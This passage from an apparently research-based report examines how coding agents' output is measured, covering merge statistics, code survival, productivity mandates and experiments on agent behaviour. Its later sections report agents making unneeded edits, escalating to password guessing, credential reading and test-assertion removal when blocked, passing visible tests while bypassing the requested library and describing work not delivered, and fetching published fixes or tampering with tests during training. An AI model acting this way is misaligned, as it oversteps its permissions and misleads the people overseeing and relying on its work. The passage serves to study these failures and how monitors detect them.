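| Requests in the sample | 33,596, open or closed | 31,268, closed only |
| Merge rate | 71.48% | 76.80% |
| Counts in the regression | Lines, files, failed checks, review comments, review revisions | Commits, files, directories |
| Files changed | Odds fall by about 0.1% per file (p ≈ 0.01) | No significant association (p > 0.01) |
| Largest effect per unit | Odds fall by 15% per failed check | Odds fall by 5% per commit |

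The two results for files could be almost the same. Ehsani and colleagues call an effect significant when its p-value is below 0.05, while Pham and Ghaleb report only that theirs is above 0.01. A p-value of 0.02 would therefore count as an effect in the first paper but not in the second.

The coefficient for files also depends on which other variables are in the regression. A request that touches many files usually spreads over more directories and often needs more commits. When a regression includes all three counts, the coefficient for files reflects only what the file count adds once the other two are known. The commit count may account for much of the association between file count and merging, because it partly reflects problems with the request. An agent that has to fix a failed build or answer a reviewer's objections needs several commits, instead of the one it would need if its first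 version passed review. In that case, the extra commits are a symptom of the problem that prevents the merge, and squashing them into one wouldn't make a merge more likely.

Ehsani and colleagues' regression also uses raw counts, which are poorly suited to changes that span several orders of magnitude. It assumes that going from 10 lines to 110 has the same effect on the odds as going from 100,000 to 100,100, so a few enormous requests can shrink the estimated effect for all the others. Cliff's delta avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the sizes. The regression coefficient for lines is −0.0000028. Ehsani and colleagues interpret this as a 1% fall in the odds for each additional line, but with that coefficient a 1% fall would take about 3,600 lines.

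The samples also differ in a way that could affect the result. Both contain the same 24,014 merged requests, but Ehsani and colleagues count the 2,328 requests that were still open as unmerged, while Pham and Ghaleb leave them out. If large requests wait longer for a reviewer, more of the open requests would be large, and counting them as unmerged would make unmerged requests look larger.

Neither regression accounts for task type. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation requests, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements, and Pham and Ghaleb found that documentation requests had about 26% fewer commits than new features. Suppose the merge rates for documentation and bug fixes are the same at every size, and that documentation makes up 70% of small requests but 30% of large ones, with bug fixes making up the rest. Maintainers would then merge 78% of small requests and 70% of large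 ones, even though size had no effect.

The mix of agents could have the same effect. OpenAI's Codex submitted 65% of the requests, and maintainers merged 82.6% of them, compared with 51% for the other four agents together. They merged even Codex's bug fixes more often (82%) than documentation changes by GitHub's Copilot (61%). If Codex's requests also tended to be smaller, a comparison of sizes would partly be a comparison of agents. Comparing requests of different sizes by the same agent, for the same type of task and in the same project, would better isolate the effect of size.

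Comparing agents with people by number of commits would also be misleading. Agents' pull requests changed a median of 90 lines in one commit, and people's changed 88 lines in two. Counting commits would make the person seem to have done twice as much, although the amount of changed code is about the same. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) also found that commits made with agents' help were larger than those people wrote alone.

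### What rejected fixes cost

Once an agent submits a large diff, somebody may have to read it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) studies bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in the same collection. Maintainers closed 1,497 of the 3,225 fixes (46%) without merging them, and the paper examines 306 of these unmerged fixes in detail.

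Excluding cases where the agent itself failed, the median diff ranged from 81 to 293 lines depending on the reason for rejection. It was largest for fixes with technical problems, mostly failed builds and tests. Fixes with an incorrect or unsuitable implementation had a median of 103 lines. That is close to the median of 90 lines for all closed agent requests, so a reviewer can't identify a wrong fix by its size and has to read the code.

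Rejected fixes also received about as many comments as merged ones. The median was two for merged fixes and ranged from one to 4.5 for rejected fixes, depending on the reason for rejection. Abujadallah and colleagues conclude that almost half of the comments are wasted. That may be a little harsh, since a comment explaining why one fix is wrong can help with the next. They also infer reviewers' effort from the number of lines and comments, not from time spent. For about half of the sample, they couldn't find a clear reason for the rejection.

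Some reviewers object to size itself. One maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". From the agent's side, a large pull request may look like a lot of finished work. But if nobody has time to review it, it may be less likely to be merged than a smaller change with the same fix.

A large diff isn't always a sign of carelessness, though. Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the Claude Code requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human ones, and the most common combination was a new feature with tests. The tests make the diff longer but also easier to check.

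### How much agent-written code reaches the commit

Pull requests show only the code that an agent or its user decided to submit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studies the stage before submission, using almost 18,000 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. For each file, the study's program replays the agent's edits in order, tags every line the agent introduced, and checks which of these lines appear in the commit.

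The paper gives two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Efficiency counts lines that the agent later rewrote as wasted work, while survival excludes them. As of September 2026, efficiency was 59.4% and survival was 65.4%. Together, the two rates show where the missing lines went. Of every 1,000 lines an agent writes, 594 reach the commit. Those 594 are 65.4% of the lines left when the agent finished, so about 908 lines (594 / 0.654) were left at that point.

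| Stage | Lines |
|---|---|
| The agent writes | 1,000 |
| The agent replaces or removes its own lines | −92 |
| Left when the agent finishes | 908 |
| The user deletes or overwrites | −314 |
| Reach the commit | 594 |

A live counter of lines written would therefore show 68% more than the developer eventually commits. The diff at the end of the agent's run would leave out the 92 lines it rewrote, but most of the loss comes later, when the user decides what to keep. While the agent is still working, no monitor can count the lines the user will keep, just as it can't count surviving edits during a benchmark run.

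The share of lines that reach the commit isn't stable, so multiplying every line count by 0.594 is unreliable. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the share was only 44.3%. The agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed, from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. A manager who used April's rate in September would have underestimated the committed code by a quarter.

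The true rate may be lower than either figure, because a developer who abandons a session completely never commits its log. The calculation also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to commits. The true rate could instead be higher if users delete an agent's code but reuse it in another form. This seems to be rare, since the code didn't reappear in any form in 92 of the 100 deletions that the researchers checked by hand.

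A high survival rate also doesn't show that code is good. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines reached the commit, compared with 55.9% when the user and the agent shared the work. But an automated scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for human-only commits. Scanners raise false alarms, and the kinds of project may differ. Still, more lines probably survived in vibe coding partly because these users checked less of what they kept.

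### A company that doubled its merged requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. These records allow an unusually direct test of what happens when an activity count becomes a target.

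Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because early adopters already submitted far more requests before they started. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to allow for company-wide trends. Their basic model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ Postₜ + εᵢₜ,

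where yᵢₜ is the number of requests by developer *i* in month *t*, and αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between developers. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used the AI tools, Post marks the months after the mandate, and ε is whatever the model can't explain. Because the output is a logarithm, a β₁ of 0.11 means about 12% more requests.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the company announced the mandate, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with further use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited AI use, and the researchers regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

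The developers' additional requests were larger, and a greater share of them were features and bug fixes. The developers didn't reach the target by splitting each piece of work into several small requests, which would have been the easiest way to game it. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. So a target doesn't always lead to padding, at least when a reviewer still has to approve each request.

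Much of the gain depended on heavier workloads for reviewers. Each handled about twice as many requests, and since the added requests were larger, the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Automated review soon covered more requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Economists' multitask model predicts this, because the target was based on merges, not careful reading.

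The share of requests that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is evidence that quality didn't collapse, but it is weaker than it would have been before the mandate, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were looking less closely. With twice as many requests, a flat rate also means about twice as many reverts.

### From lines of code to releases

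After code is merged, several steps remain before people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two changed. The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

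| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The easier a quantity is for an agent to produce, the more it grew. A company would report a 17-fold improvement if it counted lines, but 30% if it counted releases. Lines per release grew about 13-fold. Even file and line counts, which often appear together on dashboards, give very different impressions of the same work.

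Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that each step still needs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with equal weights shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code arriving for review, H the reviewers' effort and Y the amount of reviewed software, with

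Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (X) and reviewers' effort (H) both start at 1, the output of reviewed software (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code while reviewers' effort stays the same raises Y to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y to only 1.26. After the first doubling, the line count would keep rising, but the amount of reviewed software would barely increase.

Release counts are also an imperfect measure, because a team that releases a new version every month could put twice as many features into each one without releasing more often. To better estimate the value to users, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. They found a broad rise in new apps since mid-2025, although SourceForge changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of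 new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

### Targets for using AI

Some employers require their staff to use AI. He et al. cite Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The easiest way to check such a requirement is to count tokens, because the provider already counts them for billing.

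Companies pay for tokens, so a target for token use would reward spending. An employee could meet it by running the same task three times or by having the agent reread the whole project before each question, and a usage chart would show both as activity.

Token counts would mislead even if nobody deliberately inflated them. In SWE-chat's vibe-coding sessions, agents used a median of 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines, roughly three times as many as in shared work. The median cost per 100 lines was $2.71, compared with $0.92 in shared work. Ranking developers by tokens would tend to favour those who paid the most for the same amount of committed code. The company in He and colleagues' study set its target in pull requests and put no limit on tokens, so its success is weak evidence of how people would respond to a token target.

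### Fifteen million lines a month

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that went from about four million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. The practitioner who described it, one of 20 interviewed, could find no way to put a monetary value on the lines. The tool was "clearly" doing something, but the organisation didn't know how much of its output was useful.

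This is one person's account, and the higher figure is a projection. The account shows that a company can count its output very precisely without knowing the value of any of it. The same practitioner thought a rise in the number should get people's attention as an early warning, but opposed using it to manage performance. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, 65.8% rated it effective to use code volume as a diagnostic signal and not as an objective.

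Another interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, which nobody can read, and that colleagues had started to give up. The interviewee warned that someone who generates code quickly can slow down the whole project by leaving others to deal with it. If output were measured by individual line counts, the fast developer would get credit for the extra code, while the delay it caused would lower everyone else's counts.

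Timing developers, an alternative to measuring their activity, has also become difficult. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much faster developers finish tasks with AI than without it. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small. Recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. METR believes developers probably gain more speed from AI than they used to, but considers its new data an unreliable guide to how much.

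### Whether lines of code still count for something

The standard argument against measuring productivity in lines of code is older than AI agents. Two programs can do the same job at very different lengths, and the shorter one is often easier to maintain. A programmer who simplifies the code gets a negative score, as Bill Atkinson did at Apple. Lyu and colleagues note that people have long recognised both lines and commits as poor measures of productivity.

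Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, disagrees in part. He argues that before agents, a software engineer produced 50 or 60 lines of production-ready code on most days and 200 on an exceptionally good one. If agents let the same person produce a thousand lines of debugged code, he considers that a meaningful improvement, as long as the code is just as well tested and maintainable. He adds that doing this takes a great deal of skill.

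Willison's claim covers only finished lines of constant quality, while most dashboards count whatever the agent has written. By SWE-chat's figures, about 40% of the agent's lines would have to be removed before the two counts could be compared. Vibe-coded commits also have a higher rate of security problems, which is a reason to doubt that the remaining lines are all of equal quality.

The evidence on how long merged code lasts is more favorable to him. At Pham and Ghaleb's removal rates, 927 of every 1,000 new functions from agents remain, compared with 959 of every 1,000 from people. That difference could hardly cancel out a large gain in output. The results from He and colleagues also partly support him, since the company's developers merged more and larger requests without a rise in the revert rate.

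Demirer and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with his argument. Going from 55 lines a day to 1,000 is an 18-fold increase. They measured a similar increase, 17.3-fold, but releases rose by only 30%. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code or features that nobody needed. Willison observes that agents make it easy to add a feature that would once have taken a week and so wouldn't have seemed worth building. Other lines may be good code waiting for review. This second explanation fits Willison's account of the new limit, which is that he can produce code a hundred times faster but can't keep up with a hundred times as much of it.

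Line counts used to be somewhat informative because writing a working line took a person time. An agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, so the count now depends much less on effort or understanding. The count may still be useful to an experienced developer who reads and tests all the code before counting it, but the total alone doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

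## Experiments on unneeded edits and on checks the agent can see

Experiments can show how the same agent behaves when it gets a different instruction or can see a different measure, because researchers can keep the task the same and change one condition. Records from GitHub and companies show what became of large changes, but not what the agent would have done under other conditions. The most direct way to test edit counts as a measure is to give the agent a task that needs no edits.

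### Tasks that are already done

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix before the agent started work. The agent still got the original bug report, so the right response was to find that the bug was gone and leave the code unchanged. Agents will also get such reports in real use, because someone may have already fixed the bug in another pull request. The paper cites an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

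A run counts as an abstention if nothing remains of the agent's patch after the researchers remove changes to tests, comments and documentation. An agent can therefore add a test that confirms the repair without losing credit. Even when they had a working environment and the full Git history, in which the latest commit contained the repair, the five models made unneeded code changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

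Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best, with 130 abstentions and 70 runs containing unneeded edits. The number of changed lines of code is zero for the 130 correct runs and positive for the 70 wrong ones, so ranking by that number puts every wrong run above every correct one. A rule that halts runs without file changes would also treat correct runs as failures, as Kawazoe's file check did when an agent correctly found that its ticket was already finished.

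Checking the Git history and trying to reproduce the bug before any edit are two of the best predictors of a correct abstention, but neither appears in a diff. Sonnet checked the history in 63.8% of the runs in which it abstained and 31.4% of those in which it edited. It tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49.2% of the runs with an abstention and 30.0% of those with an edit. These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, with about 80% precision and 75% recall against human annotations.

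### What the instruction changes

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four instructions on the repaired tasks, and on the same tasks in their original, broken state.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 abstains on repaired code | GPT-5.4 mini abstains on repaired code | Sonnet 4.6 fixes the real bug | GPT-5.4 mini fixes the real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
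| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

As the second row shows, telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code gave it its highest success rate on real bugs and its lowest abstention rate on bugs that were already fixed. The differences in success rate are within the margin of error, but a developer who chose a prompt by success rate alone would have picked the worst one for stale reports. A harness message telling an idle agent that it has changed no files probably has a similar effect, but this is an inference, because these agents got their instruction only once, at the start.

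Some unneeded edits happen even when the agent notices the repair. In 79.5% of runs with the third instruction, Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was already fixed, but it abstained from editing in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it changed the code anyway. With the fourth instruction, it recognised the repair about as often (81.0%) and abstained in 80.5%. Under the fourth instruction, a report without edits is an acceptable result, whereas under a rule against idle runs it is not. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest moved its abstention rate from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the noise.

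An empty diff can also mean the agent failed. In a further test on 150 tasks, the code contained a weaker model's failed repair and still needed fixing. Given only the bug report, Sonnet changed no code in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini changed none in 77.3%. The fourth instruction raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%.

GPT-5.4 mini with that instruction therefore made no edits in 88.5% of the tasks that needed no change and in 93.6% of the tasks that needed one. If half of its reports were stale and half concerned such failed repairs, a run with no edits would be correct about 49% of the time (0.885 / (0.885 + 0.936)). This figure is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but it means that a monitor could learn almost nothing about the state of the code from seeing that this agent made no edits.

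### Tasks that the agent cannot finish alone

In other cases the code needs an edit that the agent can't make. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench by taking 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and interfering with the environment in twelve ways.

| Kind of blocker | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The source files are read-only | Ask for outside help |
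| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report it as unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A Git command fails once | Try again |
| Mismatch | 1 | The reported bug is already absent | Report this and change nothing |

Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, both with and without a tool for handing the problem to a human. This produced 19,371 trajectories.

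To tell sensible persistence from wasted effort, Chen and colleagues mark the step at which an agent has seen enough to know what is wrong. Each blocker has a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the errors to expect, the findings that would reveal the cause and any recovery attempt the agent should make first. A program compares the card with each tool call and its result. The evidence is sufficient at the first step *t* for which

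F(t) ≥ k, D(t) = 1 and R(t) = 1.

F(t) is the length of the longest unbroken series of expected failures so far, and *k* is the length the card requires. D(t) becomes 1 when a result shows the cause. R(t) becomes 1 when a required recovery attempt fails. If the card requires no recovery attempt, R(t) is always 1.

For a read-only file system, *k* is 1, because one error message shows both the failure and its cause. For a lost connection to the machine, *k* is 3, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two failures. When Python can't find a required package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. These thresholds are the researchers' choices, and reaching them doesn't prove that repair is impossible.

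In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a project whose source folder belonged to the system's administrator account. By step 5 it had tried to edit the code and been refused, found out who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It spent its remaining steps retrying the edit, trying to gain administrator rights, editing a throwaway copy of the code and disabling the failing test. A monitor that counted steps or edits would have recorded a lot of activity, although V, the chance of finishing correctly, was close to zero unless someone restored access.

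With persistent barriers and no handover tool, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average, but still used their entire budget in 33.5% of runs. These figures combine models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Tool calls after sufficient evidence, average | Runs that used the entire budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% |
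| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% |

Weak coding ability doesn't explain the long runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B had the lowest success rate on the unblocked tasks, 43.1%, but almost never used its entire budget. Haiku solved 59.8% of them and used its entire budget nine times out of ten when blocked.

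A detector for repeated actions would catch only some of this. When the agent lost its machine early in the run, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated a call it had already made after the evidence became sufficient. Haiku's share was 5.9%, although it made 74 such calls on average. Roitman's rule for identical tool calls would probably stop Kimi soon and let Haiku continue, even though neither could get the machine back.

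The extra activity can also do harm. In 3.8% of the runs with persistent barriers, agents made requests that Chen and colleagues class as unsafe, such as guessing passwords, trying to read protected credentials or removing assertions from existing tests. All the unsafe requests they detected came after the evidence was sufficient.

In matched pairs of runs, adding the handover tool cut the share that used the entire budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by reporting that they hadn't verified the result, so the tool and its instructions probably helped partly by making it more acceptable to stop. They also led to a few cases where agents gave up too early. Ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, ended in a request for help with a connection fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

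Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. When the monitor recognises certain combinations of errors, it reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible. On 102 other tasks, requests for help with persistent barriers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. A script restored the environment after each accepted request, and the share of blocked tasks the agent went on to solve rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on unblocked tasks hardly changed. The monitor uses the errors to assess the obstacle, which can't be done with a step count or a file count.

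ImpasseBench's mismatch condition resembles the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues but has stricter scoring. The agent must submit an empty patch and also report that the bug is absent. Only 10.7% of runs met both requirements, and the handover tool made little difference. In 66% to 96% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent had already run code showing that the bug was absent before it made any change to the source.

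### Tests that the agent can run

Counts of passing tests are better than counts of edits, but an agent that can see its score may work toward the score. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two production versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent a working data table written with React, a web interface framework. The agents had to rebuild the table in Angular, another framework, as a library of reusable components. One version used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, and each did the task nine times.

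The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour and never let an agent read them. In six runs, the agents couldn't run the tests either. In the other twelve, they could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed. In six of those twelve, the researchers also warned the agents to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

The tests run on a small demo application rather than on the library itself, because a table component does nothing until an application displays it. An agent can write the sorting code in the library and have the demo use it, or write it directly in the demo. Code in the demo can pass the tests even though nobody can reuse it, so a passing score doesn't show that the agent added sorting to the library as requested.

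Ma and colleagues' second measure, which the agents never saw, covers four parts of each result: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A part counts as bypassed if the demo does that work itself.

| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts bypassed in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't run the tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Can't run the tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
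| Can run them, with the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Can run them, with the warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Can run them, without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Can run them, without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The run that scored 161 fits the pattern, because that agent had access to the tests but never ran them. In the 11 runs where the agent ran them, it passed 221 or 222. In seven of those runs, at least one part bypassed the library. One agent that passed 221 tests put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library, although its closing message described one.

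Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by disabling library functions and running the tests again. All 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the resizing code in one of GPT's libraries, so the tests weren't using that code. The same change to one of Claude's libraries made 12 of the 29 fail.

In four runs, all by Claude, the agent passed every test with a library that the demo really used. These libraries were clearly better than the incomplete ones Claude wrote without the tests, so the results don't show that agents do better without tests. But even these four runs lacked the unit tests and packaging file that Claude had supplied in every run without the tests. This looks like the effect Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which effort shifts away from tasks that nobody measures.

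In 12 of the 20 bypassed parts, the agent wrote the behaviour twice, once in the library and again in the demo. Both copies add to the line count. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and nobody told the agents to treat passing them as the goal. It is still gaming in the broader sense used here, which doesn't require intent.

The experiment covers one task and three runs per agent in each condition, so it can't show how common the problem is. The prompts with and without the warning also differed in other ways. The experiment does show that an agent can score nearly perfectly on accurate tests even when the product is missing, which is one argument for hiding some of a monitor's checks from the agent.

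### Warnings about code quality during the run

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested whether showing agents a measure would improve their code. After every turn that changed code, the harness could send two kinds of report. The complexity report named any changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and is usually one more than the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops. The coverage report named functions with changed lines that the agent's own tests never ran.

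A control group got the same instructions at the same points but no measurements, so the comparison separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of a reminder. Four models worked on three benchmarks: Commit0 (rebuilding Python libraries), SlopCodeBench (extending a program as its specification grows) and SWE-EVO (updating existing projects to their next release).

The main outcome was "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. If function *f* has complexity c and n lines, then

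erosion = (sum of c√n over functions with c > 10) / (sum of c√n over all functions).

The complexity reports lowered erosion for every model on SlopCodeBench and Commit0. On SlopCodeBench, erosion with the reminder alone ranged from 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna, and the reports brought it close to zero for all four models. On Commit0, the reports removed about half of the erosion for three models and most of it for Luna. The effect on SWE-EVO was smaller and statistically clear for only two models.

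Giving agents both reports didn't detectably change any model's success on hidden tests, but the intervals are wide enough to allow losses of six percentage points or more on each benchmark. In one further analysis of SlopCodeBench, the odds of passing a test were 18% lower with the reports, so they may slightly reduce correctness. The abstract's statement that the feedback works "without affecting held-out correctness" is stronger than the evidence supports.

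Erosion can also fall without the program's logic becoming any simpler. Suppose a program consists of one function with 11 decision points and therefore a complexity of 12. Its erosion is 1. If the agent moves some of the code into two new functions, the three might have complexities of 5, 5 and 4. Erosion falls to 0, but the program still makes the same 11 decisions. The split may make the code easier to read and test, or it may just spread the same tangled logic over three functions.

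To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that are called only once back into their callers, in both groups, and measured again. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained on SlopCodeBench and 3% to 46% on Commit0. Most of the improvement therefore depended on splitting functions.

They also used measures that the agents hadn't seen. On SlopCodeBench, these mostly showed that the code had improved, and total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models. On Commit0, branching hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM, and the complexity reports had no detectable effect on how much of the code the hidden tests covered. The simplification was therefore real on SlopCodeBench but doubtful on Commit0, a difference the erosion score alone wouldn't have shown.

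Feedback on one measure sometimes worsened another. Coverage reports on their own raised erosion on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models. For Haiku, the reminder without any figures lowered erosion by 0.383, and the complexity reports lowered it by only another 0.045. Telling a model what the harness checks can apparently produce most of the reduction.

### Training on a reward that can be wrong

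Unlike feedback, which affects one run, training changes the model itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model is trained to maximise an imperfect score. One model supplied this proxy score, and a second, "gold" model stood in for human judgement. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

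At first, better answers are the easiest way to raise the proxy score, so the true score rises too. Later, improvements become harder to find and the model gains more from the scorer's mistakes. The true score therefore peaks and then falls, as progress did after ten files in the earlier example of files touched. The proxy score doesn't show this decline, so only another measure can show when to stop.

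Passing tests is now a common basis for rewarding coding agents, and it can mislead in a similar way. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model to repair software and rewarded repairs that passed the tests. Some runs passed because the agent had looked up the published repair or tampered with the tests. The team then trained another version with a monitor that searched each trajectory for such shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one.

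A "clean" pass is a run that passes the tests without triggering the monitor. The total pass rate is the sum of the paper's rates for clean and other passes.

| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
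| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

Choosing between the two models by tests passed would favor the one trained without the monitor on all three benchmarks, even though its clean pass rate is about 20 percentage points lower on average. The training curves resemble those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton because the pass rate could keep rising while the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training.

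The clean rate is also a proxy. It depends on the same monitor that shaped the second model's rewards, and a run counts as clean if the monitor misses its shortcut, so the team updates its list of shortcuts during training. The clean rate may also understate how often the first model could succeed without shortcuts, because some runs that took one might have succeeded anyway.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, describes the same kind of problem, with agents fetching a project's published fix and building their patch from it. One agent decided to download the latest version of matplotlib and inspect the relevant files there. Such a patch passes the tests, but it doesn't show that the agent could repair a fault nobody has fixed yet.

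### Whether anyone has rewarded diff volume

A limited search found no experiment that trained a coding agent on how many files it touched or lines it changed, or that showed an agent either count as a score. The closest result is a side effect reported in *The Verification Horizon*. The Qwen Team used a language model to score web pages from their source code and screenshots, because tests can't judge appearance. Models trained on these scores wrote increasingly long styling and script code, which raised their scores. When a judge operated the page in a browser instead, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

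The judge in that experiment tended to give longer code higher scores, so training produced longer code even though nobody had set a reward for length. A developer who rewards some other apparently sensible measure could likewise end up with larger diffs without deciding to count lines.

The claim that directly rewarding diff volume would produce padded diffs is an inference from related results. Agents given complexity reports on SlopCodeBench went back and edited 87% to 94% of the named functions, so they respond to a number that the harness keeps showing them. An instruction to edit made GPT-5.4 mini change working code more often. Training on tests raised the pass rate partly through shortcuts, even though passing a test is harder than increasing a diff's line count, which any edit does.

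The size of the effect is much less certain. Real training would probably combine a diff bonus with a reward for passing tests, which would limit the damage from padding. Developers might also notice many pointless edits sooner than they notice a borrowed repair. At the company in He and colleagues' study, a target for merged requests didn't lead to obvious padding, but the developers were people rather than AI agents, and reviewers still had to approve each request.

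In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with bonuses of different sizes for each changed line, and score them all on hidden tests. A cheaper version would use the design of Chapados and colleagues, showing some agents a running count of files touched while a control group gets only the reminder. Including tasks that are already fixed would show whether the count alone makes agents edit working code.

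## When the agent reports its own progress

An agent's report can contain information that edit counts don't. When the agent in the billing example finds the faulty date comparison, it hasn't changed any files, but a monitor would learn from a message describing the fault that the chance of success has risen. Self-reports are also easy to set up, because the same request works for any task. They are therefore the usual alternative to activity counts, and many harnesses use them to decide when to end a run.

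### From a "done" tool to a turn without a tool call

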